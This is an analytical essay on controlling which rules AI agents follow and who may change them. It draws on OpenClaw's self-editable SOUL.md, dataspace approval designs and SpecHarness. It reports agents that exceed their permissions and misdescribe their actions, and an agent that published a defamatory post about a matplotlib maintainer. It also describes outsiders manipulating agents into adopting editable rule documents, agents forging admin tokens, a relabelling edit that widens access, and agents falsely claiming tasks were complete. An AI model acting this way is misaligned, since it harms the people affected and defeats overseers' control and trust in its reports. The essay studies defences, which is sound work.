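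AI companies now treat these failures as reasons to hold back a model. In 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. Fayyazi and colleagues quote the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization, and how it communicates back to the user". If a model exceeds its authority and then misdescribes what it did, a user who relies on its summary won't see the evidence that its permissions need tightening. The later GPT-6.2 Astra took few forbidden actions in Zhao and Lin's tests, but the tests scored its tool calls, not how truthfully it reported them.

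## Documents that define an agent's role, and who may edit them

After the deletion, the PocketOS agent quoted rules from two documents, Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. Many agents get their role from prose documents like these. If an agent can edit such a document, the document may contain only the agent's own view of what it may do. An agent that answers from memory instead of rereading the document may also describe an old version or a rule that nobody wrote.

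### A file the agent may rewrite

OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md and loads that file into the model's input. The *SOUL.md template* ends with a line addressed to the agent: "This file is yours to evolve." The agent may update the file as it learns who it is, and need only tell the user when it does.

The user therefore depends on the agent to report its own edits. If the agent edits the file and doesn't mention it, or describes the edit wrongly, the user will be wrong about the agent's instructions.

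OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises users to keep SOUL.md for voice and style, and to put operating rules in AGENTS.md. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos* that an OpenClaw agent can modify both files, so keeping the rules in AGENTS.md does not protect them.

According to the template's one line about permission, the agent should check before "public or outbound actions nobody asked for". OpenClaw has also published a version in which the agent should check with the user before acting externally when in doubt. An agent that is allowed to rewrite the file can delete either line.

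### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's examination of the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work often. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication,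 but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator switched between models from several companies. The agent's role therefore persisted between sessions through its files rather than through any single model.

The operator published the SOUL.md file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It had one short rule against obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh found no sign of a conventional *jailbreak*, text designed to get around a model's safety training. Nous Research, which makes an agent called Hermes, scans its SOUL.md file for injected instructions before loading it. A scan like that would probably not flag an ordinary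 line like "Don't stand down".

The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. The free speech line contains the misspelling "ammendment", and Shambaugh thought it sounded distinctly human. But the operator said that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and it could have picked up ideas there.

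Several other lines closely match a stock prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide, which users paste into the agent to have it rewrite its own SOUL.md. Both include a ban on opening with "Great question", the rule that "Brevity is mandatory", and the phrase "Charm over cruelty". So much overlap is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the operator used the prompt, because that version of the guide dates from May, three months after the incident. If the operator did use it, OpenClaw's developers drafted those lines, the operator adopted them, and the agent put them in the file. Shambaugh took lines written in an AI style as evidence that the agent had edited its own role, but a stock prompt would also explain them.

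The prompt may also explain why Rathbun's file has no rule requiring the agent to check before acting in public. One of its instructions is "Delete every rule that sounds corporate", which covers anything that could appear in an employee handbook, including a rule like that. Nobody has shown that the file ever contained one. But an agent that followed this instruction could remove a limit on its authority when it was only supposed to improve its tone.

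Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. In the most likely version, the operator wrote several lines of SOUL.md and the agent edited or added others.

The agent's own account did not establish who wrote the file. "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me", it said in a blog post. A model cannot tell from the file who wrote each line, and the model that wrote the post may not have been the one that made the edits. If the operator had kept a version history that the agent could not alter, it would have shown when each line appeared and, if the agent and the operator had separate user accounts, who saved it.

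### When outsiders can change the rules

Shapira and colleagues invited twenty researchers to probe a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks. In one case, an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt a shared rule document that the outsider could still edit. The agent later followed harmful rules added to the document, removed people from a chat server, and passed the document to another agent. In another case, someone posing as an agent's owner got the agent to rewrite its own instruction files.

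One agent rejected more than a dozen cruder attempts, in which messages were made to look like system commands, possibly because they arrived as requests from a stranger. The other agent had already saved the shared document in its memory as a source of rules. Shapira and colleagues collected individual cases, so they cannot say how often either result occurs. But if an owner approves a document once and doesn't control later edits, the owner has in effect approved whatever the next editor writes.

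If the lamp company kept its $100 refund limit only in a file like this, anyone who could edit the file, or persuade the agent to edit it, could raise the limit. If the payment service instead took the limit from the finance manager's table, the same edit might lead the agent to attempt larger refunds, but the service would still reject any over $100.

### A rule file changed by review

Software teams already control edits to shared text through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before they become part of a project's official version. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) apply this process to the rules that coding agents follow. The team keeps its standing rules in a file that agents load at the start of every session, and it adds new rules only by reviewed pull request.

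In one invented example, a senior engineer has corrected the same mistake in agents' code three times. The engineer turns the correction into a general rule, the team reviews it, and an automatic check flags any code that breaks it. An agent that notices the repeated corrections may also draft the rule for the team to approve. The team would still be the rulebook's author, however much of it an agent drafted this way.

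The team can record authority in the same way. For example, agents may install routine software updates alone, but they need a human-approved plan before changing the code that handles logins. The team revises these levels of authority as it sees how the work goes, so an agent that does well can gain more freedom, but only if the team agrees. When the specification leaves something open, the agent stops and asks, citing the clause it can't resolve. The team saves the answer with the specification, where the next agent will find it.

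A file's name does not show whether changes to it require review or the agent can rewrite it freely. Díaz and colleagues list AGENTS.md among the rule files that a team might control by review, but OpenClaw uses the same name for a file that its agents can rewrite. Review does not protect the file if the agent can approve its own pull request. If the agent can edit the copy in its working folder, the next session might load that copy instead of the approved version.

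Reviewers can be overloaded too. Díaz and colleagues cite a report by the software company Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers, in which AI adoption came with 98% more merged pull requests and a 91% increase in review time. An overloaded reviewer could easily miss one changed word in a rule. The team might therefore require a named person to approve every change to the rule file, even if it reviews ordinary code more lightly.

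Even a well-controlled rule file is text, like the tool lists in Uppala's experiment, and a model that reads it may not follow it. Díaz and colleagues write that a constraint no tool can enforce is "a wish rather than a constraint". They also describe the benefits of their approach as predictions that still need testing with real teams.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

AI companies also write documents that apply to a model wherever it works. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and showing care.

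Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains how OpenAI divides authority. The company writes the Model Spec and sets the outer boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict. The revision added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the change is probably smaller than the new structure suggests.

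OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its own work. Anthropic's constitution names Amanda Askell, an Anthropic researcher, as its primary author and credits several Claude models as contributors. Anthropic also asked Claude models for feedback on the text, but this did not make Claude an author in the sense used here, because Anthropic decided which words to adopt. Anthropic also writes that it does not treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the document is right, since training on the text shaped that endorsement.

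Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist oversight through deception or sabotage. The constitution also says that if an agent passes on an approval it cannot give itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in the Armagas case, where a manager's word could not establish that his superiors had agreed.

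Both documents explain whose instructions a model should follow, but neither contains the lamp company's refund limit, so the company still has to supply it.

| Document | Who can make a change binding | How the rule is normally consulted |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | The owner or the agent | The model reads it in its input |
| Reviewed rule file | The team | The model reads it in its input |
| Model Spec or constitution | The company that trains the model | The model relies mainly on its training |
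| The lamp company's refund table | The finance manager | The payment service reads it |

### Looking up a rule from memory

People outside the model wrote the Model Spec and the constitution, but that does not make a model's account of them reliable. An agent usually works without the full text in its context. If a company asks its agent whether the developer's rules allow something, the agent answers from what it learned in training without consulting the document, so its answer is a self-report.

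A model can remember much of a document it was trained on. In 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its character and values, which he published as *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the model had been trained on a real document, and said that such extractions were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate. Readers needed Anthropic's confirmation because they could not tell from the model's output which passages were right.

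An agent that perfectly remembers the rules it was trained on can still be out of date. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that when OpenAI published the revised Spec, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document. Until OpenAI trains a model on the new text, the model might accurately describe rules that the company has replaced. The lamp company would have the same problem if it trained an agent on its refund table and then changed the limit.

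Training on a document also may not produce the behaviour the document describes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. Similarly, a company that trained its agent on sample refund decisions and tested it on similar ones could overestimate how well the agent would behave in other situations.

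Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over much better than others, since Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. The lamp company can't tell which of its situations resemble Claude's training, so it can't assume that a principle Claude follows elsewhere will also guide how it handles refunds.

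Putting the relevant text in the agent's input solves part of the problem, because the agent then reads the current wording and an edit takes effect as soon as the software loads it. But the agent still decides what the text means and whether to act on it, as it does with access rules in a system prompt. A payment service that reads the finance manager's table does not depend on the agent's memory or interpretation.

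The finance manager can test whether the payment service checks the limit in the table by lowering that limit to $60, without telling the agent, and having the agent attempt a $90 refund on a test account. If the service blocks the refund at once, it is reading the table. If such refunds go through until somebody retrains the agent, the company has been relying on the agent's memory.

### When written rules run out

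The best argument for relying on an agent's judgement is that no one can write a rule for every situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values so that they can judge well in cases their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

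Anthropic argues in the constitution that rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. It also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. Results from Kutasov and colleagues give this argument some support, because training that involved reasoning about dilemmas carried over better than practice on cases similar to the test.

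The matplotlib case shows what outside permissions can miss. The operator had authorized the agent to blog and to answer comments, so a check on whether it could publish a post would have allowed the attack. A rule requiring approval for posts about named people would have caught it, but somebody would have had to think of that rule first. An agent with better judgement would have accepted the rejection or asked the maintainers what was wrong with its code. Judgement could also have covered what PocketOS's rule about git commands left out.

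Judgement is also hard to teach through documents, and models need it most in difficult cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its new examples don't teach a model what to do in such cases, because their answers are overdetermined.

An agent has to use judgement for a large share of its decisions. A written limit can't settle how the lamp company's agent should answer an angry customer, which of two permitted remedies is fairer, or whether a cracked shade counts as damage in transit. The agent should also use its judgement to refuse some things it is allowed to do, such as giving a $60 refund to an obvious fraudster, and to recognise when the rules are so unclear that it should stop and ask.

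Understanding why a limit exists doesn't give an agent a reason to decide how much authority it has. If a finance manager limits refunds to $100, an agent that understands why may correctly predict that the manager would approve a particular $180 refund, but the manager still hasn't approved it.

Anthropic's constitution favours firm rules where mistakes could do serious harm, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Large payments, access to private records, deletion of live data and changes to the agent's own permissions each meet at least one of these conditions, so rules should govern them. The company using the agent therefore needs a record of permissions that the agent can't edit, and software that checks that record.

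Inferring what a user wants can lead an agent to exceed its permissions. The revised Spec includes guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out people's intentions, which could help an agent choose between two flights it is allowed to book. But Michael and Roesner's Claude chatbot bypassed their approval setting, apparently because of such an inference. An agent can use context to judge what people want, but it should not use that judgement to override a limit they have set.

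The argument from judgement becomes harder to answer if agents get better than finance managers at deciding refunds. The $100 limit would then mostly block good decisions, and customers would wait for a supervisor who added nothing. That would be a strong reason for the manager to raise the limit after looking at the agent's record, much as Díaz and colleagues' team revises its levels of autonomy, but not a reason to let the agent raise it. The manager might be wrong about how good the agent is, and a limit the agent controls would not protect against that mistake.

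Emergencies are the hardest case because a supervisor may not be available. Suppose a customer writes at midnight that a $180 lamp is smoking and asks for the money to replace it. The company could plan for this with a rule that lets the agent refund up to $300 when a customer reports a fire risk, as long as it alerts a supervisor at once. The agent would judge whether the message describes a fire risk, and the manager's rule would determine what it could pay. Without such a rule, the agent can still tell the customer to unplug the lamp. It can also hold the refund until morning and draft a rule for the manager. A recent data-sharing design similarly lets agents draft rules but not publish them.

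## A data-sharing design in which agents draft rules but cannot publish them

If the lamp company's agent drafts an emergency refund rule overnight, the rule should take effect only once the finance manager adopts it. Lee and Lee work out how to guarantee this for companies that exchange trade documents in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026). The companies belong to a *dataspace*, a network in which members keep their own data and share it under agreements that software enforces. Each company runs a *connector*, a program that checks the agreement before allowing a transfer.

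Exporters, shippers and customs agencies use such networks to share certificates of origin, which state where goods were made. Thousands of small exporters keep this information in their own formats. An AI agent could read an exporter's old database, match its columns to a standard vocabulary, and draft a policy on who may see which fields.

In Lee and Lee's example, the fields fall into three classes. The exporter lets a customer's main agent read some of them for customs clearance, and sets a lower ceiling for any helper agent that the main agent brings in:

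| Class | Fields | Main agent | Helper agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0, public facts | Product code, country of origin, issue date, certificate number | May read | May read |
| F1, commercial quantities | Quantity, weight, declared value | May read | May not read |
| F2, identities | Exporter, producer, consignee (who receives the goods) | May not read | May not read |

The agreement also requires removing F2 fields from any data before an agent receives it. The ceiling therefore allows a helper that checks product codes, but not one that looks up whether the consignee is a risky customer.

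### Subject to the rules, but not their author

Under Lee and Lee's principle, agents are subject to the rules but never set them. An agent may write an entire draft, but it can't make the draft binding.

They want to avoid what they call the *authorship hazard*, in which an agent writes the policy that governs it. The hazard remains even if the agent that drafts the exporter's policy and the agent that later requests the data are different programs. A customer could plant an instruction in a column name or sample value that the drafting agent reads, and so shape the policy that governs the customer's own agents.

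The International Data Spaces Association, which develops standards for these networks, has a different proposal. *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments* (Turkmayali, 2026) describes a credential that links each agent to a legally responsible company and records its model, tools and purpose. The connector verifies the credential before any transaction. Lee and Lee instead name the agent as a party in the data agreement, so that the software that interprets the agreement also judges each of the agent's actions. They argue that a single check avoids the disagreements that could arise between two separate ones. In both proposals, software other than the agent makes the decision. Turkmayali writes that "the model may propose" while a policy engine authorizes.

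### Four conditions for keeping an agent out of the rulebook

Lee and Lee state their guarantee as Proposition 1. Let *M* stand for the published policies together with the register of terms they use. The proposition has four conditions:

1. The agent has no action that publishes a policy.
2. The publishing software accepts a policy only with an approval ticket issued by a separate approval service.
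3. No sequence of actions available to the agent, however long, produces such a ticket.
4. When two companies conclude an agreement, its terms are the policy that the data's owner has stored at that moment.

If all four hold, nothing the agent does changes *M*, and the agent has only rights that were already in *M* when it received them.

The proof is short because the conditions rule out each way the agent could change *M*. To change *M*, the agent would have to publish something, and it has neither the action nor the ticket. It could try to negotiate a more generous agreement than the published policy allows, but the owner's software fills in the stored terms whatever the agent asks for. Since no single step changes *M*, no sequence of steps does. Harrison and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide safety in general, but their result does not prevent this proof, because the agent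 has no command that edits the permissions.

Lee and Lee tested the last condition in twelve negotiations with open-source connector software. The owner's software refused their requests for policies that didn't exist. It accepted five requests that misstated the terms of real policies, but answered each with the published terms. The requester's software rejected those because they didn't match the request. All three completed agreements matched the stored policy. In one, a request that quoted an old offer received a newer and more generous policy. An agent can therefore end up with terms it never saw, but only if somebody published them.

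Lee and Lee did not attack the other three conditions to test them. Those conditions depend on how well a company guards its approval service, and PocketOS shows how that protection can fail. If an approver leaves a login token in a file that the agent can read, the agent can issue its own ticket and the guarantee no longer applies. Lee and Lee assume that the trusted parts stay secure, but they acknowledge that a determined agent will probe them. In the OpenAI incident that reached Hugging Face, agents used a flaw in the package service to turn a forged administrator token into a valid one, and later stole the key that signed such tokens.

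In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for agents that write their own tools. An agent can add a program to its toolset, but the program runs only with permissions the agent already has. No agent can grant itself permissions, and an agent that creates a helper cannot give the helper more permissions than the agent has. The researchers used a proof checker to prove several of these properties, but only for individual checks, not for the whole system. They also note that the software enforces whatever the human chose and can't ensure that the choice is good.

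### What the agent can still influence

Proposition 1 doesn't prevent an agent from writing a bad rule that a person then approves. The agent cannot issue the ticket, but it writes the text that the ticket covers. Lee and Lee warn against reading the proposition as a security guarantee for the whole system.

They therefore add several protections around the approver:

- The approver sees each draft as a set of changes to the current policy, so a small edit can't hide in a long document. An exporter's first policy has nothing to compare with, so it always gets a fuller review, in which a person confirms the class of every field.
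- Software flags changes that appear to loosen the rules and sends them to two approvers.
- Each approver can act on only a limited number of flagged drafts in a given period. The rest wait in a queue, whose length everyone can see.
- The approval ticket works once, expires quickly and contains a *hash*, a short code computed from the exact text that the approver accepted. If anyone alters the draft afterward, the code no longer matches and publication fails.

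Eisenach and colleagues use a hash for the same purpose. An agent may edit a build script, the instructions for assembling a program, but only a human can approve it, and any later edit cancels the approval. Cancelling approval after each edit would have helped in Shapira and colleagues' study, where an outsider kept editing a shared rule document after an agent had adopted it.

### Ninety edits to one agreement

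Lee and Lee made 90 separate changes to the certificate agreement to find out which edits matter and whether software would flag them. They fixed the experiment's design before generating the edits. They then compared the policy's decisions before and after each edit on 344,512 requests, which covered every mix of seven requesters, eight purposes and 6,152 combinations of actions and fields (7 × 8 × 6,152).

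Of the 90 edits, 75 changed what the policy authorized or weakened a duty. The other 15 had no effect, for example because they loosened one rule while a stricter rule still applied.

Lee and Lee then tried software that compares only the text of the old and new policies. Some of its instructions were ambiguous. "Removes a prohibition", for instance, could mean only deleting one, or it could include narrowing one so that it covers fewer cases. They tested a narrow and a broad reading:

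| Type of edit | Edits | Had an effect | Missed, narrow reading | Missed, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a permission | 15 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Widen a condition | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove or narrow a prohibition | 24 | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| Remove or weaken a duty | 13 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Change who receives a permission | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Loosen the ceiling for helpers | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower a field's class | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
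| Total | 90 | 75 | 39 | 6 |

The narrow reading missed more than half of the edits that mattered. A developer could easily have built that version from the written instructions and believed it worked. The broad reading flagged every harmful change to the policy's text, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect. The narrow reading flagged two of those.

Lee and Lee chose the edits to be harmful, so these counts show which kinds of edit can get through, not how often agents would propose them. One author wrote the edits, the program that evaluated them and the software under test. A second evaluator gave the same results on test cases, which guards against coding errors but not against a shared misreading of the rules. Neither evaluator was part of a real connector, and the standard connector software rejected the vocabulary the experiment needed.

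### Relabelling the consignee

The last row of the table is the most important finding. In one of those edits, the agent proposes moving the consignee field from F2 to F0, which looks to an approver like a label correction. The policy's wording does not change. The permission still covers F0 and F1, the ceiling for helpers is still F0, and the duty still requires removing F2 fields.

But the policy now allows 80 requests that it previously denied, 64 from the main agent and 16 from a helper. The helper may now look up whether the consignee is a risky customer. The duty to remove F2 fields still runs every time, but it removes two fields instead of three, and no error or warning shows that anything is missing.

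Better software for comparing policy texts would not find this, because the two texts are identical. The labels have to be under the same control as the policy. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019) give US federal agencies similar advice in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*. Access systems use attributes, such as a person's role or a file's classification, both to write rules and to enforce them, so agencies need to have those attributes "established, issued, stored, and managed under an authority". Military systems have long treated lowering a document's classification as a security decision in its own right.

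The lamp company could easily make this mistake. Suppose its refund table lets the agent refund up to $100 to retail customers and up to $500 to trade customers. The finance manager controls the table, and the payment service checks it every time. But the agent also updates customer records as an ordinary part of answering mail. If it changes a customer from "retail" to "trade", the payment service will correctly allow the $180 refund. The agent has then raised its own limit without changing the table, perhaps in good faith because the customer's letter mentioned a shop. The company could prevent this by letting the agent propose a new customer type but not save it.

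Lee and Lee would keep the labels in a central register and send every label change to two approvers, even when the change makes a field more sensitive, because raising a field's class can also weaken protection. For example, if a rule required a log entry whenever an agent read an F1 field, the rule would no longer cover a field moved to F2. Any agreement that relies on a changed label would also go back for review. With this addition, the broad reading missed none of the 75 edits. Lee and Lee modelled the register in their experiment but haven't built it.

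Other definitions need the same protection. Policies in these networks use short terms, and a separate file links each term to its full meaning. Editing that file can therefore change what a policy requires even if the policy's text stays the same. The experiment did not include such edits.

### Removing protected fields before the model sees them

A good policy can still fail if nothing carries out the duties it imposes. Ordinary connectors control whether a transfer happens, but they do not remove names from a document or delete it after 30 days. Those duties fall to the company that receives the data, which can be sued for ignoring them. An AI agent cannot be sued, and it may pass the data to other agents that the exporter does not know about.

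Lee and Lee's software turns a duty in the agreement into a filter on a tool's response. When the agent requests a certificate, the filter removes the F2 fields before the response reaches the model. They tested 105 cases in which a certificate contained protected fields. The data bound for the model included those fields in all 105 cases when the duty was stated in the prompt, and in none when the filter was used. Hiding tools from the model, as Uppala's proxy did, made no difference, because the agent was allowed to use the certificate tool.

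No model took part in those 105 cases, and the result for the prompt was inevitable because a model that receives the whole certificate as input has received the consignee's name, however well it behaves. A second experiment with nine model configurations is more informative about behaviour. When requests tried to extract protected values, models with only the prompt revealed them in 56 of 219 answers. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, gave 47 of those 56 answers, and three configurations never revealed any protected values. With the filter, no model revealed a protected value. The models completed 219 of 220 legitimate requests both with and without it.

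A good model can therefore keep a secret when told to, at least in these tests. But the exporter agreed that the customer's agent would not receive the name at all, and the exporter does not control which model the customer uses. Models can also reveal a value while trying to protect it. In a separate set of 895 attempts to extract protected values, 52 answers leaked one, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted the protected value.

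The filter failed when a protected value appeared outside its named field. For example, a remarks box might repeat the consignee's name, as in "deliver to the rear entrance of Marlowe Lighting". The value got through in all seven of Lee and Lee's cases where a simple text search could detect such a leak. Real trade documents contain remarks, descriptions and scanned pages, and nobody has measured how much protected information is in them. The perfect score on the 105 cases therefore applies only to neatly structured data.

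Lee and Lee don't want a model in the enforcement path, because it would sometimes make mistakes. That seems too strict for free text, where their filter catches nothing. A model could search the remarks for names and remove more than the filter does, as long as it couldn't restore a field the filter had removed. Its mistakes would then remove some useful text but would not release anything the filter protects.

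Two other gaps are harder to close, and Lee and Lee list both as unsolved. The design checks each request separately, so an agent could combine several permitted steps into an outcome the exporter would have forbidden. An agent can also pass information to a helper that isn't allowed to read it by writing it in a message.

### Delay and staffing

Checking the agreement before each tool call took about 20 milliseconds, or roughly one second over a 50-step plan. The lamp company's customers would not notice the delay when waiting for a reply to a letter, but it could matter for an agent that makes thousands of calls.

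Saving each decision for five seconds removed almost all of the delay. But when the owner withdrew the agreement, the software allowed another 99 actions before it stopped. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in saved results. A version that checked the agreement but not the separate list of withdrawn agreements allowed 439 actions in the 30 seconds after the withdrawal and was still allowing them when the test ended.

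The people who approve drafts cost more than the delay. Suppose *N* companies each submit λ drafts in a period. A share π of these are first policies, which always need the fuller review, and the software flags a share *e* of the rest. If *K* approvers can each review *C* drafts, they keep up as long as

*N*λ[π + (1 − π)*e*] ≤ *KC*.

Lee and Lee set *C* at 20 and *e* at about 0.71. One approver can then serve 138 companies if each submits 0.2 drafts per period and 5% of the drafts are first policies, but only 20 companies if each submits one draft per period and all are first policies. A network of 5,000 companies would need at least 37 approvers even at the lowest rate of drafts.

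The flagging rate of 0.71 comes from a constructed set of 380 drafts, 290 of which were attacks, so it is probably far too high for normal use. Lee and Lee calculate that if 99% of drafts were harmless and 2% of those changed a label, the software would flag only 2.8% of all drafts. One approver could then serve about 1,300 companies in the first example. But the formula counts one review for each flagged draft, while the design sends each one to two approvers, which would roughly double the staff needed. The flagging rates also come from the narrow reading, which missed many harmful edits, and nobody has measured how much more the broad reading would flag.

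Each company could instead review its own drafts and send only changes to labels and shared terms to the central approvers. With 0.6 drafts per company, three central approvers could serve 5,000 companies if 2% of drafts needed central review, but only 292 if 34% did, the share in the constructed set. In a single business like the lamp company, the finance manager can do all the reviewing, since refund rules rarely change.

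### When approval becomes a habit

These calculations cover how many drafts people can process but not how well they read them. Lee and Lee recorded which edits the software would send to an approver but did not measure whether approvers would catch them. Nobody knows, for example, how many approvers would notice that relabelling the consignee opens up 80 requests.

Evidence from coding agents is discouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, it replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

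The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so employees guarding their company's data might do better. Anthropic also published these figures to support a product that replaces most permission requests with an automatic check by a separate model. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it allowed.

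This is a serious argument for having models do more of the checking. A model that doesn't tire may judge the thousandth command better than a person. But the argument doesn't support letting an agent define its own permissions. The checking model is separate from the working agent, and people can add rules that the checking model must never override. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

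Reviewers may also relax over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. The approval rate for code written by people in the same projects did not rise.

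Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The fall in comments doesn't settle the question, because reviewers comment mostly when they want something changed, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The study does show that a rising approval rate is easy to measure, and a company could treat a rise as a signal to test its reviewers with a few planted errors.

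People may review decisions more carefully when the decisions are rare and easy to understand. The Claude Code users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Plans may just be wrong more often, or be more a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that the lamp company should ask its finance manager to approve a change to the refund rules once a month rather than 50 refunds a day. Eisenach and colleagues save human attention in a related way. Their agents don't ask before taking actions that the software can undo or that a person has limited in advance. When a person does have to decide, the screen describes the action's effect instead of showing a raw command.

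The same idea would improve the review of labels. An approver who sees only "consignee: F2 to F0" has to work out the consequences. Lee and Lee's evaluator already calculates them, so the screen could show that the change would let 80 more requests through, including the consignee lookup. Somebody should test whether approvers catch more harmful edits when they see this.

### Who decides that a job is done

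Some permissions depend on whether the agent has already done something. The lamp company might allow a $90 refund only after the agent has checked the photographs of the damage. If the agent can record that check as done without looking at the photographs, it can give itself permission to pay the refund, even though the finance manager wrote the rule and the payment service enforces it.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, address this problem with a system called SpecHarness. Under their principle, an agent's own assessment can never establish that it has met a requirement. The system works as follows:

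1. A language model reads the task, the guidelines and the instructions for the agent's tools, and turns them into a list of obligations. Each obligation has a link to the text it came from.
2. An obligation can block the agent only if software can reliably check it. Vague requirements remain as advice.
3. The agent plans and acts as usual, but it cannot write in the *ledger*, the record of which obligations it has met.
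4. After an action, separate software examines the result and records a pass or a failure. If the check itself breaks down, the ledger does not change.
5. If somebody later changes a file that a check relied on, the old result no longer counts and the software has to repeat the check.
6. The agent can finish only when every mandatory obligation has an up-to-date pass.

The entries in the lamp company's ledger would come from the payment service and the mail server, so the agent could not change the ledger by saying that it had paid a customer and sent a confirmation.

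Li and colleagues tested seven models on 87 tasks from SkillsBench, in which agents use tools to produce files, and on 1,042 decisions from GuideBench, in which they apply written guidelines. Official tests, which neither the agents nor SpecHarness could see, determined whether each result was right. The table gives averages for the seven models:

| Measure | Ordinary agent | With SpecHarness |
|---|---|---|
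| SkillsBench tasks passed | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| SkillsBench requirements not met | 17.4% | 9.3% |
| SkillsBench runs accepted as complete but failing | 32.8% | 12.8% |
| GuideBench decisions passed | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| GuideBench requirements not met | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| GuideBench decisions accepted as complete but failing | 13.8% | 6.9% |

We can learn little about ordinary agents' judgement from their high false completion rates, because Li and colleagues counted every ordinary run as ending in an accepted claim of success. Under that definition, the false completion rate should equal the failure rate. It does for every model on GuideBench and for three of the seven on SkillsBench. For the other four, the published rate is lower than the failure rate, which doesn't fit the definition. Kimi K3, for example, failed 39.1% of the SkillsBench tasks but has a false completion rate of 32.2%.

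GPT-5.6 Sol failed 14.9% of the SkillsBench tasks when using SpecHarness. The system accepted the failed work as complete in 6.9% of all tasks and withheld acceptance in another 8.0%, so it stopped about half of the failures from passing as finished work.

SpecHarness also told agents what they had got wrong and let them try again, so the higher pass rates don't come only from keeping agents out of the ledger. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Li and colleagues removed individual parts of the system. Without the rule that only verified evidence can update the ledger, the pass rate fell slightly, from 85.1% to 81.6%, but false completions rose from 6.9% to 25.3%. This is the best evidence that the rule itself matters, although the versions may have used different amounts of computing.

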